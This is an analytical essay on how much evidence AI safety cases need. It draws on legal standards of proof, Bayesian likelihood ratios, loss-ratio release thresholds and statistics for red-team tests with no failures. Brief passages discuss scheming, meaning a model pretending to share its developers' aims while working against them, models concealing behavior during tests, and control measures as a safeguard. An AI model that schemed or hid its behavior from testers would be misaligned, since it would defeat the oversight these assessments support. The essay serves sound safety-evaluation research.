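Extensive documentation can hide gaps in a safety case. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the aircraft's safety case had been the best opportunity to catch the design flaws behind the fire. The people who prepared it missed that opportunity. The work had become a paperwork exercise, and they had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified.

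Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for thirty years. That record was relevant evidence, but one would expect the same record from an aircraft with a rare and dormant fault. The engineers treated weak evidence for a broad claim as conclusive, so they had little reason to search for the fault. Haddon-Cave also complained that safety cases in general had grown so long and detailed that readers lost sight of the main dangers.

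Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that rubber-stamp a decision, and they worry that AI developers may produce them too. Bloomfield and Rushby warn against verbose cases with evidence included "just in case". A reviewer with two hundred weak results to read has less time to notice a gap in the evidence, such as the lack of any test with internet access.

Weak items can also lead a reader to underrate the strong ones. In *The Dilution Effect* (1981), the psychologists Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley found that people made less extreme predictions from informative details about a person once they also read uninformative ones. A reader who averages the strength of the items would behave this way. If one test rates nine out of ten for strength and three others rate three, the average is only 4.5. But under Bayes' rule, an independent result with a likelihood ratio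 above 1 always raises the odds. Developers still have to write for readers who average, even though averaging is a mistake.

Because these objections apply mainly to the argument and the worry about selective reporting mainly to the record, a developer can address both by keeping a complete record of tests and writing a short argument that cites only the results its claims depend on. Reviewers from outside the team that wrote the case must then check the record for anything the argument leaves out. This takes time, but it avoids choosing between a selective safety case and an unreadable one.

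### Stating the strength of each result

Another remedy is to admit a weak result only with a label that states its strength and the exact claim it supports. The label works much like a judge's instruction to a jury about how to use a piece of evidence. For the company's exercises, it might read: "This result is strong evidence that this model, with these tools and prompts, cannot do these exercises. It is weak evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, based on an expert's estimate that the test misses 60 per cent of capable models."

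The official note to the 2023 amendment says that judges should, where possible, receive an estimate of a forensic method's error rate. For a safety claim, the most important error rate is how often the test misses a dangerous model, and a label attached to the result may be of little use without an estimate of that rate.

American courts have already found that labels can sound more rigorous than they are. Under the Department of Justice's standard wording for its forensic experts, an examiner who identifies the source of a tool mark is reporting "extremely strong support" for a common source. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* points out that this is only the examiner's opinion, though it sounds statistical. It also mentions a digest in which forensic experts overstated their conclusions in about 25 per cent of reported federal criminal cases. One reason experts overstate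 is that a properly qualified opinion has less effect on the people deciding the case.

Developers have a similar incentive, because an honest label makes their safety case less persuasive. They should therefore not make the final decision on labels. Barrett and colleagues recommend outside "safety-case red-teamers" whose job is to find flaws in the developer's reasoning, and these reviewers would be well suited to checking the labels.

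A rule against exaggerated language would not do much good either. The committee considered a general ban on overstatement, but some members feared endless arguments over whether words such as "definitely" went too far. It settled on requiring that the opinion not go beyond what the method supports. Reviewers of safety cases could likewise compare each claim with the test behind it, without arguing over wording. Such labels would prevent many misreadings, but they would not shorten an overlong case or reveal a test that the developer never mentioned.

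### Weak signs of danger

Three considerations seem to favor admitting weak signs of danger more readily than weak signs of safety. The developer bears the burden of proof, missing a danger may do far more harm than raising a false alarm, and developers have little reason to invent evidence against their own models.

Part of the apparent asymmetry arises because a sign of the capability is stronger evidence than a clean result. On the poor test, a capable model shows a sign 40 per cent of the time and a harmless one 5 per cent of the time. A sign therefore has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of danger, while a clean result has a ratio of only 1.6 in favour of safety. If the prior probability that a model is dangerous is 10 per cent, a sign raises it to 47 per cent and a clean result lowers it to just under 7. Reviewers who take the sign more seriously are weighing the evidence correctly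 and need no special rule to do so.

A sign that really is weak, such as a single ambiguous transcript in which the model seems to be planning an attack, should certainly enter the record, but so should the transcripts that show no such planning. Recording only the alarms would be as selective as recording only the clean results. If reviewers saw only the alarms from the ten poor tests, about 40 per cent of harmless models would have at least one against them. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that excessive caution can lead to the rejection of good systems.

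Evidence of safety and evidence of danger should be treated differently at the later thresholds. A developer needs enough evidence to accept a safety claim as a premise, but a doubt counts even if nobody has accepted that the model is dangerous. In Assurance 2.0, a credible defeater stands until somebody shows that it is mistaken or changes the system or the case to address it. The company would therefore have to investigate the ambiguous transcript, perhaps by repeating the scenario fifty times, but the transcript alone would not prevent release. How much evidence of danger should prevent release depends on how bad it would be to release a dangerous model or hold back a safe one.

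Several people have proposed a separate document for signs of danger. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a countercase, which argues for the opposite of the safety case's main claim. Clymer and colleagues, in an early paper on AI safety cases, briefly proposed that reviewers read a "risk case" alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. That history is a fair warning, but a method that failed as a replacement might still work as a supplement. A countercase would at least collect weak signs of danger in one place, so that reviewers could see whether they support the same conclusion.

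### Where the courtroom comparison fails

Courts can set a low bar for relevance partly because an opposing lawyer will cross-examine the witness and call others. A safety case normally has one author, so shaky evidence may go unchallenged unless the company appoints someone to argue against it, as OpenAI does when it has a second staff member write a dissenting report. Without such a challenge, admitting everything is riskier than it is in court.

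Courts also divide the work differently. Judges can keep evidence from jurors who might misuse it, but the reviewers of a safety case are often experts, and the person who decides what to exclude may also decide whether the system is safe. Someone who has read a misleading result can't easily forget it, so it usually makes more sense to explain the flaw than to remove the result. Senior executives are more like jurors, since they may have limited technical background, as Barrett and colleagues note.

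Courts sometimes exclude good evidence for reasons unrelated to the truth. The notes in the U.S. Code mention items that the police obtained through an unlawful search. Excluding them protects people's rights, and society accepts that some verdicts will be wrong as a result. A safety case has no such reason to ignore a finding. If an employee discovers a dangerous capability through an unauthorised test, the company may discipline the employee, but its reviewers still need to know about the capability.

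A court also has to reach a verdict about a past event using the evidence the parties bring. The judge in Joiner could not commission a better study of electricians. A safety case reviewer who finds the evidence too weak can ask for different exercises or a longer test, and the company can wait for the results. Even approval is provisional, because the model, its tools and its users will change.

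Finally, the law fixes a standard of proof for each kind of case, such as "more likely than not" in most civil trials, rather than leaving judges to set one for each defendant. Some engineering fields have comparable standards. For example, the aircraft software standard DO-178C sets how much assurance work engineers must do for each level of risk. Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no such standard, so developers must decide for themselves how much evidence is enough.

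## Setting the threshold for a decision

A developer deciding whether to release a model can err by releasing an unsafe model or by holding back a safe one. How much evidence of safety it needs depends on how much worse the first mistake would be than the second.

### Deriving the threshold from the costs of error

Lawyers worked out this reasoning for trials long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1968, John Kaplan proposed that courts should choose the verdict with the lower expected harm, meaning the harm of a mistake multiplied by its probability (*The Legal Concept of Evidence*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The encyclopedia's *Legal Probabilism* gives an example in which convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so a court should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 90 per cent. In a civil trial, where the two mistakes seem equally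 bad, any probability above 50 per cent is enough.

The same calculation works for releasing a model. Let the cost of a needless delay be 1 and the cost of releasing an unsafe model be L, the loss ratio. If p is the probability that the model is unsafe, releasing it has an expected cost of p × L, and holding it back has an expected cost of 1 − p. The developer should release the model only if:

p × L ≤ 1 − p, or equivalently p / (1 − p) ≤ 1 / L

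The left side of the second inequality is the odds that the model is unsafe, after all the evidence. By Bayes' rule, those odds equal the prior odds of danger divided by the likelihood ratio in favour of safety. The evidence therefore has to satisfy:

likelihood ratio ≥ L × prior odds of danger

In the earlier example, a model had a 90 per cent prior probability of lacking a dangerous capability, so the prior odds of danger were 1 to 9. If L is 100, the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of at least 100 / 9, or 11.1. A clean result on the poor test, with a ratio of 1.58, falls far short, but one on the good test, with a ratio of 19, is enough. If L is only 10, the required ratio is 1.11. The prior alone then falls just short of the threshold, and a clean result on the poor test is enough to change the decision.

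When L is 100, the poor test can't affect the release decision. The company would hold the model back whether it skipped the test, got a clean result or found a sign of danger. It therefore has no reason to run the test to justify release, though the test might still help with some other decision.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) derives the same rule but inverts the likelihood ratio, putting the probability of the result in a dangerous model on top. A smaller ratio is then stronger evidence of safety, and it must be at most 1 / (L × prior odds). For L = 100 in this example, that limit is 0.09. The poor test still fails, with a ratio of 0.63, and the good test still passes, with a ratio of 0.053.

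L depends on how likely a disaster is as well as how bad it would be, because a model with a dangerous capability does harm only if somebody misuses it and nothing stops them. If a disaster would be 10,000 times as bad as a needless delay, but only 1 per cent of releases of such models would lead to one, L is 100. Erik Lillquist objected that Kaplan's calculation also leaves out the value of correct decisions. One can answer this by comparing how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to hold it back with how much worse it is to hold back a safe model than to release it.

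### Different decisions need different thresholds

A company usually has more than two options. It might offer the model to a few vetted customers, add a safeguard, release the model to everyone or let anyone download its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The table applies the rule to each option, again with a 90 per cent prior. The loss ratios are invented for illustration.

| Decision | L | Highest acceptable chance of danger | Likelihood ratio needed | Poor test (1.58) | Good test (19) |
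|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to vetted customers | 10 | 9.1% | 1.11 | Enough | Enough |
| Go without an extra safeguard | 50 | 2.0% | 5.6 | Not enough | Enough |
| Release to the public | 100 | 1.0% | 11.1 | Not enough | Enough |
| Publish the weights | 1,000 | 0.1% | 111 | Not enough | Not enough |

In the second row, L compares the harm from omitting a necessary safeguard with the cost of adding an unnecessary one. The last row has the highest L because nobody can recall weights once other people have copied them.

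With only the poor test, the company could offer the model to vetted customers and would have good reason to add the safeguard. The safeguard could also change the threshold for public release. If it stopped nine out of ten harmful uses, L would fall from 100 to 10, and the weak result would be enough to justify release. The company would then need good evidence that the safeguard works, which may be easier to get than good evidence that the model lacks the capability.

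The same evidence can therefore be sufficient for one decision but not for another. Similarly, a criminal court acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder in 1995, but the victims' families won a civil case against him, which had a lower standard of proof. The likelihood ratio in the rule applies to all the evidence combined, so no single result has to reach it alone.

Kaplan's approach seems to imply that every trial should have its own standard of proof, because the consequences of error vary from case to case. Courts instead apply one standard to all criminal cases, and Ronald Dworkin's work suggests a reason: accused people have a right to have the harm of a wrongful conviction weighed consistently. AI models have no such right, but the threshold should still be fixed in advance, because a company that chooses L after seeing its results can turn a failure into a pass by lowering L from 100 to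 10. The company will be tempted to do this, since it bears most of the burden of a delay and most of the harm would fall on other people. It should set L for each kind of decision before testing begins, and people outside the company should help choose the value.

### Who bears the burden of proof

The burden of proof determines who loses when neither side can prove its case. After a clean result on the poor test, the chance that the model is dangerous is 6.6 per cent. That is too high for the company to show that the chance is below 1 per cent, and too low for a critic to show that the model is more likely than not to be dangerous. The company therefore has to hold the model back if it bears the burden, but can release it if the critic does.

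Safety cases place the burden of proof on the developer. In *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, an online survey of expert opinion, one anonymous researcher argues that developers want to release potentially unsafe systems and should therefore have to justify doing so. The survey also cites Buhl and colleagues' argument that the developer is best placed to work out reasonable safety procedures. The second argument seems stronger, because the developer can test the model in ways that most critics can't.

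The law also recognises a burden of producing evidence. A judge can require a party to supply evidence and make a finding against that party if it does not. Similarly, if a company has never tested its model on the hardest hacking exercises available, a reviewer could require the company to run them, and assume that the model can solve them if it does not.

### When reviewers disagree about the prior

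The required likelihood ratio depends heavily on the reviewer's prior probability that the model is dangerous. With L at 100, a reviewer who starts at 1 per cent needs a ratio of only 1.01, while one who starts at 50 per cent needs a ratio of 100, which even the good test doesn't provide.

Legal scholars have debated a similar question about what probability of guilt jurors should start with. If jurors presume innocence by starting at zero, no evidence can change their minds, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. If they start higher, they already suspect the defendant. Richard Posner suggested starting from even odds, though other scholars criticised the idea. A safety case presumes that the model is dangerous, but starting out certain of this would make testing just as pointless. Even odds would be a simple convention for AI, and Kaur uses them in a worked example, but they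 would be far too pessimistic for a small model whose predecessors were all harmless.

A better approach is to report the highest prior at which the evidence would suffice. *Legal Probabilism* describes a related proposal by Meester and Sjerps, who recommend showing the effect of a likelihood ratio over a range of priors. For a release decision, dividing the likelihood ratio by L gives the highest acceptable prior odds of danger. With L at 100, the good test justifies release for anyone whose prior probability of danger is below about 16 per cent, and the poor test only below about 1.6 per cent. Reviewers with priors of 3 and 15 per cent would therefore agree to release after the good test and to hold back after the poor one. A reviewer who starts at 30 per cent would still object, but the disagreement is then about whether the prior should be above or below 16 per cent, which the reviewers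 can discuss using the model's size, its training and the record of similar models.

### High probability on thin evidence

Suppose that 99.5 per cent of small models are harmless, and a company wants to release a new small model without testing it. With L at 100, the required likelihood ratio is about 0.5. Having no evidence gives a ratio of 1, so the rule appears to allow the release.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a similar problem in law. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators but sold only 499 tickets, and the organiser sues one spectator for getting in without paying. With no other evidence, the probability that this person is a gatecrasher is 50.1 per cent, which is above the civil threshold, yet it seems unjust to make the spectator pay. A higher threshold does not solve the problem. In another standard example, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and most people think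 a court shouldn't convict a prisoner picked at random, despite a 99 per cent probability of guilt.

One explanation uses the economist John Maynard Keynes's 1921 distinction between the probability of a conclusion and the weight of the evidence behind it. Weight is roughly how much relevant evidence there is, whichever side it favours. It is separate from Keynes's measure of support, discussed earlier. New evidence can lower the probability of a claim, but it always adds weight. In the case against the spectator, the probability is just above the threshold, but the evidence has almost no weight.

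Scholars disagree about what to do with this idea. Cohen based the standard of proof on how many challenges a claim has survived, which resembles the search for defeaters in Assurance 2.0. Critics replied that a challenge rarely ends in a clear pass or failure. David Kaye argued that a court should lower the probability when the evidence is suspiciously thin. This makes sense if a party may be hiding evidence, but the rodeo organiser may have nothing to hide. A court that doesn't know what is missing also has no principled way to decide how far to lower the probability.

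Dale Nance instead argues in *The Weights of Evidence* (2012) that weight should bear on whether the evidence is complete enough for a decision, which is a separate question from which side should win. *The Burdens of Proof* (2016) adds that weight should not be treated as just one more factor in an overall judgement. A reviewer who followed Nance would first ask whether the company had gathered the evidence one could reasonably expect, and only then compare the likelihood ratio with the threshold.

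Nance's approach suits AI well, and a calculation of expected losses supports it. The rule compares releasing the model with holding it back, but the company can also test it first. Take the loss from a needless delay as one unit. Releasing the small model untested carries a 0.5 per cent chance of losing 100 units, so the expected loss is 0.5 units. If the company runs the good test and releases only after a clean result, the expected loss falls to about 0.07 units, with 0.025 from dangerous models that the test misses and 0.05 from harmless models that it wrongly flags. The company should therefore run the test unless it costs more than about 0.4 units, even though the rule would allow release without it.

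The calculation also shows when to stop testing. Another test is worthwhile only if one of its possible results would change the decision and the expected saving exceeds the cost of running it. Without such a limit, a demand for more evidence could postpone every release, because there is always more to gather.

Part of the unease about the rodeo case doesn't apply to AI. The spectator would have to pay because of what other people did, which seems unfair to him. A model suffers no comparable injustice if a company judges it by the record of similar models, so such statistics can be good evidence in a safety case, though they are not a good reason to skip a test that is easy to run.

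### How engineers scale rigour to the stakes

Safety engineers demand more work when more is at stake. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, for example, requires carmakers to rate each hazard by severity (how badly people could be hurt), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters), and controllability (how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm). Losing the steering at motorway speed would rate high on all three. Together, the ratings determine a level from A up to D, or no special level for minor hazards. For software, a higher level mostly means more thorough methods and more independent checking, so the standard raises both the weight of the evidence and the confidence it should produce.

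The same factors matter for AI. Helping someone make a biological weapon is more severe than helping with a minor fraud. Exposure is greater when anyone can open a free account than when only ten vetted companies have access. A developer can block a user or withdraw a hosted model, but it has almost no control over published weights. All three factors affect L, so writing them down separately makes it harder to choose L to suit the result.

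Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that getting from everyday reliability to the reliability of aviation takes a massive increase in rigour and evidence. In their method, decision-makers record the consequences of a mistake in either direction and whether they could reverse the decision. They tried it on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. That use would need much stronger evidence than an agent that only formats internal reports, even if the underlying model were the same. Barrett and colleagues add that frontier developers don't give customers a safety case for the model itself, so the robotics company would have to make its safety argument without one.

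### Losses that may have no limit

The rule fails if L is infinite, as some people would say it is when a model might cause human extinction. The required likelihood ratio is then infinite too, so the rule forbids release however strong the evidence is. If delay also carries a small chance of extinction, perhaps because a more reckless developer would build such a model first, both options have an infinite expected loss and the rule doesn't determine which to choose.

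Barrett and colleagues faced a decision of this kind when they applied their method to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with current techniques would kill everyone and propose an international treaty to stop its development. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, rejecting the treaty would lead to extinction. Countries would lose economic, scientific and medical benefits by adopting it unnecessarily, and those that sign may fall behind those that don't. But countries could leave the treaty later, whereas nobody could undo extinction, which is some reason to prefer delaying development even if nobody can agree on L.

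A very large but finite L causes a more practical problem, because the chance of a mistake in the argument itself becomes the main limit on the evidence. With a prior of 90 per cent and L at one million, the required likelihood ratio is about 111,000. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the testers made a basic error that would let any model pass. A dangerous model then has at least a one in a thousand chance of passing, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1,000, no matter how many times the testers repeat the exercises.

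Some people set a ceiling on the probability of a catastrophe to avoid putting a number on how bad it would be. A ceiling is easier to discuss, but it still implies a loss ratio, L. A company that accepts at most a 0.25 per cent chance of releasing an unsafe model is acting as if L were about 400.

### Whether high assurance is attainable

Greenblatt (2025), in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, uses that figure as a rough limit on the total existential risk a company creates over its lifetime. He gives companies less than a 20 per cent chance of making such a case if AI that can outperform top human experts at almost all intellectual work arrives within four years. One obstacle is security, since the case would have to show that even the most capable states couldn't steal the model. The other is scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims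 while working against them.

Greenblatt's argument about scheming is a calculation of this kind. He thinks there is perhaps a 15 per cent chance that the research on scheming will turn out very favourably, and even then he might put the probability of scheming at about 3 per cent. To lower that to 0.25 per cent, a company would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of 12 or 13. That evidence might come from control measures, which are meant to prevent harm even if the model is scheming. He thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a company could not get even a tenfold improvement from these measures and remain competitive.

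Greenblatt also expects that companies unable to make the case will continue anyway, because a pause of many years would ruin them. OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to pause a major training run shows that a company will accept some delay, but pausing one run is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping for years. He adds that a relatively careful company may be right to continue, since its rivals would not stop and it could use its models to reduce the risks they create.

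That argument lowers L. If there is a 90 per cent chance that a rival would cause the same harm anyway, holding back prevents only a tenth of the expected harm, so L falls from 100 to 10. But every developer can reason this way, so each might release a model on weak evidence even when all of them would be better off waiting. A regulator who can bind every company shouldn't discount L this way, so it should set a higher threshold than a company acting alone.

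Joshua Clymer, one of the researchers who answered the survey, is more optimistic about misuse. He thinks companies could already provide high assurance that their models won't help with chemical and biological weapons. He notes that Anthropic's safeguards withstood thousands of hours of attack by fairly skilled contractors, and that the company could watch black markets for ways to bypass them. For extinction-level threats from vastly superhuman AI, he doesn't expect high assurance for at least five years, because developers can't build such systems repeatedly and learn from their mistakes.

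Clymer thinks developers could become more than 90 per cent confident that a superintelligent system is safe, and perhaps more than 95 per cent after a couple of years of careful research. They would start with an AI system they trust on a limited range of tasks and use it to develop a slightly more capable system and check that it is safe. That system would then do the same for the next. Small doubts add up over these handovers, as they do over the premises of a long argument. If ten handovers are each 99 per cent reliable, the whole chain is only about 90 per cent reliable.

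Greenblatt and Clymer disagree less than these figures suggest. Confidence of 95 per cent leaves a 5 per cent chance of disaster, which is twenty times Greenblatt's limit. Release at that risk would be justified only if L were 19 or less, and it is hard to see how L could be that low for a system that might cause extinction. Buhl and colleagues hold a similar position to Clymer's on timing. They think developers can already write rudimentary safety cases but will probably need research breakthroughs to write safety cases for future systems.

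Greenblatt and Clymer would both rather see companies publish risk reports in the near term, which describe the dangers a company has found without trying to convince anyone that the system is safe. Greenblatt worries that writing a safety case encourages researchers to argue for safety when they should be looking for problems. A company that can't meet the threshold should say so, and a report that its evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1.6 when the decision requires 11 would be more useful than a strained argument for safety. But someone still has to decide whether to release the model, and if the report names no threshold, that person can choose one after reading the results.

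## What a null or inconclusive test result can show

Suppose the company sends its model 520 harmful requests and gets no harmful answers. This is a null result, meaning that the testers looked for a dangerous capability or a harmful output and did not observe one. Even if the requests are a fair sample of what attackers would send and the model isn't concealing its usual behavior, the company can't conclude that the model never gives harmful answers. A model that gives one in every thousand attempts would pass the same test more often than not.

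### The rule of three

Let p be the model's harm rate, the probability that it gives a harmful answer to any one request. If the requests are independent, the probability of a clean sheet on n requests is (1 − p)^n. A higher harm rate makes a clean sheet less likely, so one can ask how high p would have to be for a clean sheet to have a probability of only 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

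p ≈ 3 / n

When a test finds no harmful answers in n requests, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the harm rate at approximately 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. For 520 requests, the exact bound is 0.57 per cent, or one harmful answer in 174. For 2,100 requests, it is 0.14 per cent, or one in 701.

The rule of three is familiar in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advised surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a zero complication rate or had not yet had a disaster of their own. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking two questions about any claim that a treatment caused no harm: how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they studied and for how long. The rule of three deals only with the number of patients, which here corresponds to the number of requests.

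A bound of 0.57 per cent does not mean that there is a 95 per cent probability that the true rate is lower, because that probability would depend on a prior. The bound also depends on how many requests were tested, so it is not an estimate of the harm rate. If two companies test identical models and find no harmful answers, the one that tests 50 requests gets a bound of about 6 per cent and the one that tests 3,000 gets 0.1 per cent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds to make cautious decisions can backfire. Suppose an old model gave 3 harmful answers in 3,000 requests and a new one gave none in 300. Someone who compares the old model's observed rate of 0.1 per cent with the new model's bound of 1 per cent will keep the old model, although the new one may well be safer.

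How reassuring a bound is depends on how many requests the model will receive. If attackers send 10,000 such requests a month, a harm rate of 0.57 per cent means 57 harmful answers a month. A reader needs the exact numbers of failures and trials to calculate the bound. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result for which the developer had reported both.

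### How often an unsafe model passes

The same formula gives the probability that a model with a known harm rate will show no harm in a test. Kaur calls this the false-certification probability, and the table shows it for four test sizes.

| True harm rate | 520 requests | 2,100 requests | 10,000 requests | 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
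| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts. A model that fails once in a hundred attempts would almost never pass a test of that size, but a model that fails once in a thousand would pass 59.4 per cent of the time. Bringing that figure below 5 per cent takes about 3,000 prompts, and below 1 per cent about 4,600. Of the eight public test suites in Kaur's comparison, seven are large enough to meet the 5 per cent standard for a failure rate of one in a hundred, but none is large enough for one in a thousand.

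The likelihood ratio also depends on how often a model can give harmful answers and still count as acceptable. Suppose an unsafe model gives them to one request in a thousand. If an acceptable model never does, a test of 520 requests with no harmful answers is 1 / 0.594, or about 1.7, times as likely with the acceptable model as with the unsafe one. If an acceptable model gives harmful answers half as often as the unsafe one, the ratio is only 1.3, so the result is weak evidence under either definition.

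### The evidential ceiling

Every test has a finite length, which limits how strongly its result can support a safety claim. Kaur calls this limit the evidential ceiling and defines it as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds, given a fixed testing budget. When a company tests a model on a set of harmful requests, the result that supports a safety claim most strongly is no failures. The ceiling for the claim is therefore the likelihood ratio of no failures on the longest test the budget allows.

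Suppose that limit is 100,000 requests and the company wants to distinguish an unsafe model from one that gives harmful answers half as often. If the unsafe model gives a harmful answer to one request in 10,000, a test with no harmful answers has a likelihood ratio of about 150. If the rate is one in 100,000, the ratio is only 1.65. A company that starts from even odds and has a loss ratio of 100 needs a likelihood ratio of 100, so its test could justify release in the first case but not in the second, however well the model performed.

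Summarising or reanalysing the same outcomes can't raise the limit on how much evidence a null result can provide, but a stricter definition of a harmful answer can, because it may make very rare failures more common. For example, testers who count partial instructions for a weapon as harmful will see more failures from an unsafe model, so finding none will be more informative.

A null result can provide stronger evidence of safety when the test separates safe from unsafe models more sharply. Suppose that a skilled team of attackers would get a harmful answer from 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio in favour of the model being acceptable is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to match that if unsafe models gave a harmful answer once in a thousand trials and acceptable models half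 as often. But if the team would succeed against 85 per cent of acceptable models, its failure gives a ratio of only 1.5. These success rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. Strong evidence therefore also requires a low success rate against acceptable models. A company that wants to quote a high success rate against unsafe models has to measure it on a model known to have the capability.

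Each attempt by a team of attackers counts as one trial, even if it involves a hundred messages, because the attackers choose each message based on the last reply. Counting the messages separately would make one attempt look like a hundred independent tests.

Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint, and Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that the bound for zero events dates from 1983. That makes the formulas easy to check. The harm rates are a bigger weakness, because Kaur assumes them from sparse published estimates, and the verdict on existing test suites changes completely when the assumed rate moves from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. A company can partly avoid this problem by treating p as the highest rate it is willing to tolerate, which it can choose before testing and without knowing how often its model fails.

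### One failure against a clean sheet

Suppose one of the 520 requests gets a harmful answer. If the harm rate is either one in 1,000 or one in 2,000, this result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54. A test with no harmful answers would have divided those odds by 1.30, so the single failure is the stronger evidence.

Whether a clean result or a single failure is stronger evidence depends on how common the harm is. Kaur finds that with 520 requests, the two are equally strong when the unsafe rate is about one in 750. At higher rates, the clean result is stronger. At a rate of one in 100,000, a single failure almost doubles the odds of danger, while a clean result changes them by about 0.3 per cent. In a longer test, the two are equally strong at a lower rate, which is about one in 144,000 for 100,000 requests.

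Kaur uses this result to defend benchmarks against critics who consider them almost worthless. The defence is fair but easy to misread. If an unsafe model gives a harmful answer once in a hundred attempts, it should give about five in 520, so a single failure is evidence for the lower rate. A test with no failures is "stronger" evidence only in that it supports the same conclusion more firmly. In a test of this size, the unsafe rate must be between about one in 750 and one in 375 for a single failure to point towards danger and for a result with no failures to outweigh it.

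These comparisons are about how often a model does something harmful. A single success is far more informative when the question is whether the model can do it at all. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a completed task as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. If the testers reproduce the success and their procedure has only a 1 per cent chance of wrongly reporting one, the likelihood ratio in favour of the capability is about 100. A developer making an inability argument therefore can't offset one reproduced success with a few hundred failures.

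### Requests that resemble one another

The calculations so far treat every request as an independent trial, but test designers often write a few dozen templates and then paraphrase them. Suppose the 520 requests are ten versions each of 52 templates, and the model treats all ten versions of a template alike. The company has then run only 52 informative trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.57 to 5.6 per cent.

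Real versions are less alike than that. The usual correction divides the number of requests by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of requests in a group, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 requests are equivalent to about 274 independent ones. With groups of 25 and the same correlation, they are equivalent to about 153. Kaur treats these figures as a rough guide and recommends calculating the bound with a statistical model of the correlation.

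When a test samples several responses to each prompt, the share of prompts that produce a harmful response can differ from the share of responses that are harmful. For its Claude 2 model, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 harmful prompts had produced a response that graders judged more harmful than a refusal, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 per cent for the share of prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. A reader therefore can't work out the share of harmful responses, which is the figure that matters for release because users receive responses.

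When tests can be correlated, an assessor should sometimes be less confident after a run with no failures than after a run with a few. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) identifies situations where this is the case. One way this could happen is that a long run of successes suggests that the tests are all repeating one outcome, whereas an occasional failure shows that they can produce different ones. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives cautious bounds that don't require the tests to be independent.

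### Testing for absence

Most statistical tests assume that there is no effect and look for evidence against that assumption. If the evidence is too weak, the researcher can say only that the test did not detect an effect, although readers often conclude that there is none. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, reverse the starting assumption. Their test presumes that the model's success rate on the dangerous task is at least some threshold, p₀, and the developer has to produce evidence against that. A safety case places the same burden of proof on the developer.

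The developer runs n independent trials and counts the successes, k. It then calculates the probability of seeing k or fewer successes if the true rate were exactly the threshold, p₀. If that probability is 5 per cent or less, the developer may conclude that the true rate is below p₀. When k is zero, the calculation reduces to the rule of three. To conclude that the true rate is below 1 per cent, the developer needs 299 trials with no successes, 473 with one or 628 with two.

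In the company's original hacking test, for example, the model solved four of forty exercises, while apprentices solved fifteen on average (37.5 per cent). If the exercises are independent and the model's true success rate were also 37.5 per cent, it would solve four or fewer only about once in 10,000 tests. The company can confidently conclude that its model solves these exercises less often than an apprentice does.

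But the apprentice's score may be too lenient a threshold, because a criminal can try again. A model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time has a 99.5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. If the company wants an attacker with 100 attempts to have no more than a 5 per cent chance of success, the model's success rate per attempt has to be below about one in 1,950. Showing that takes around 5,800 trials without a success, which is 58 times as many attempts as the attacker makes.

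Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also adapt a sequential test, which lets the developer stop early. After each trial, the developer compares how probable the results so far are at p₀ and at some lower rate, and stops once the evidence favours one rate strongly enough. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40 per cent fewer trials on average. The developer has to fix the stopping rule in advance, because testing until the results look good gives a dangerous model extra chances to pass.

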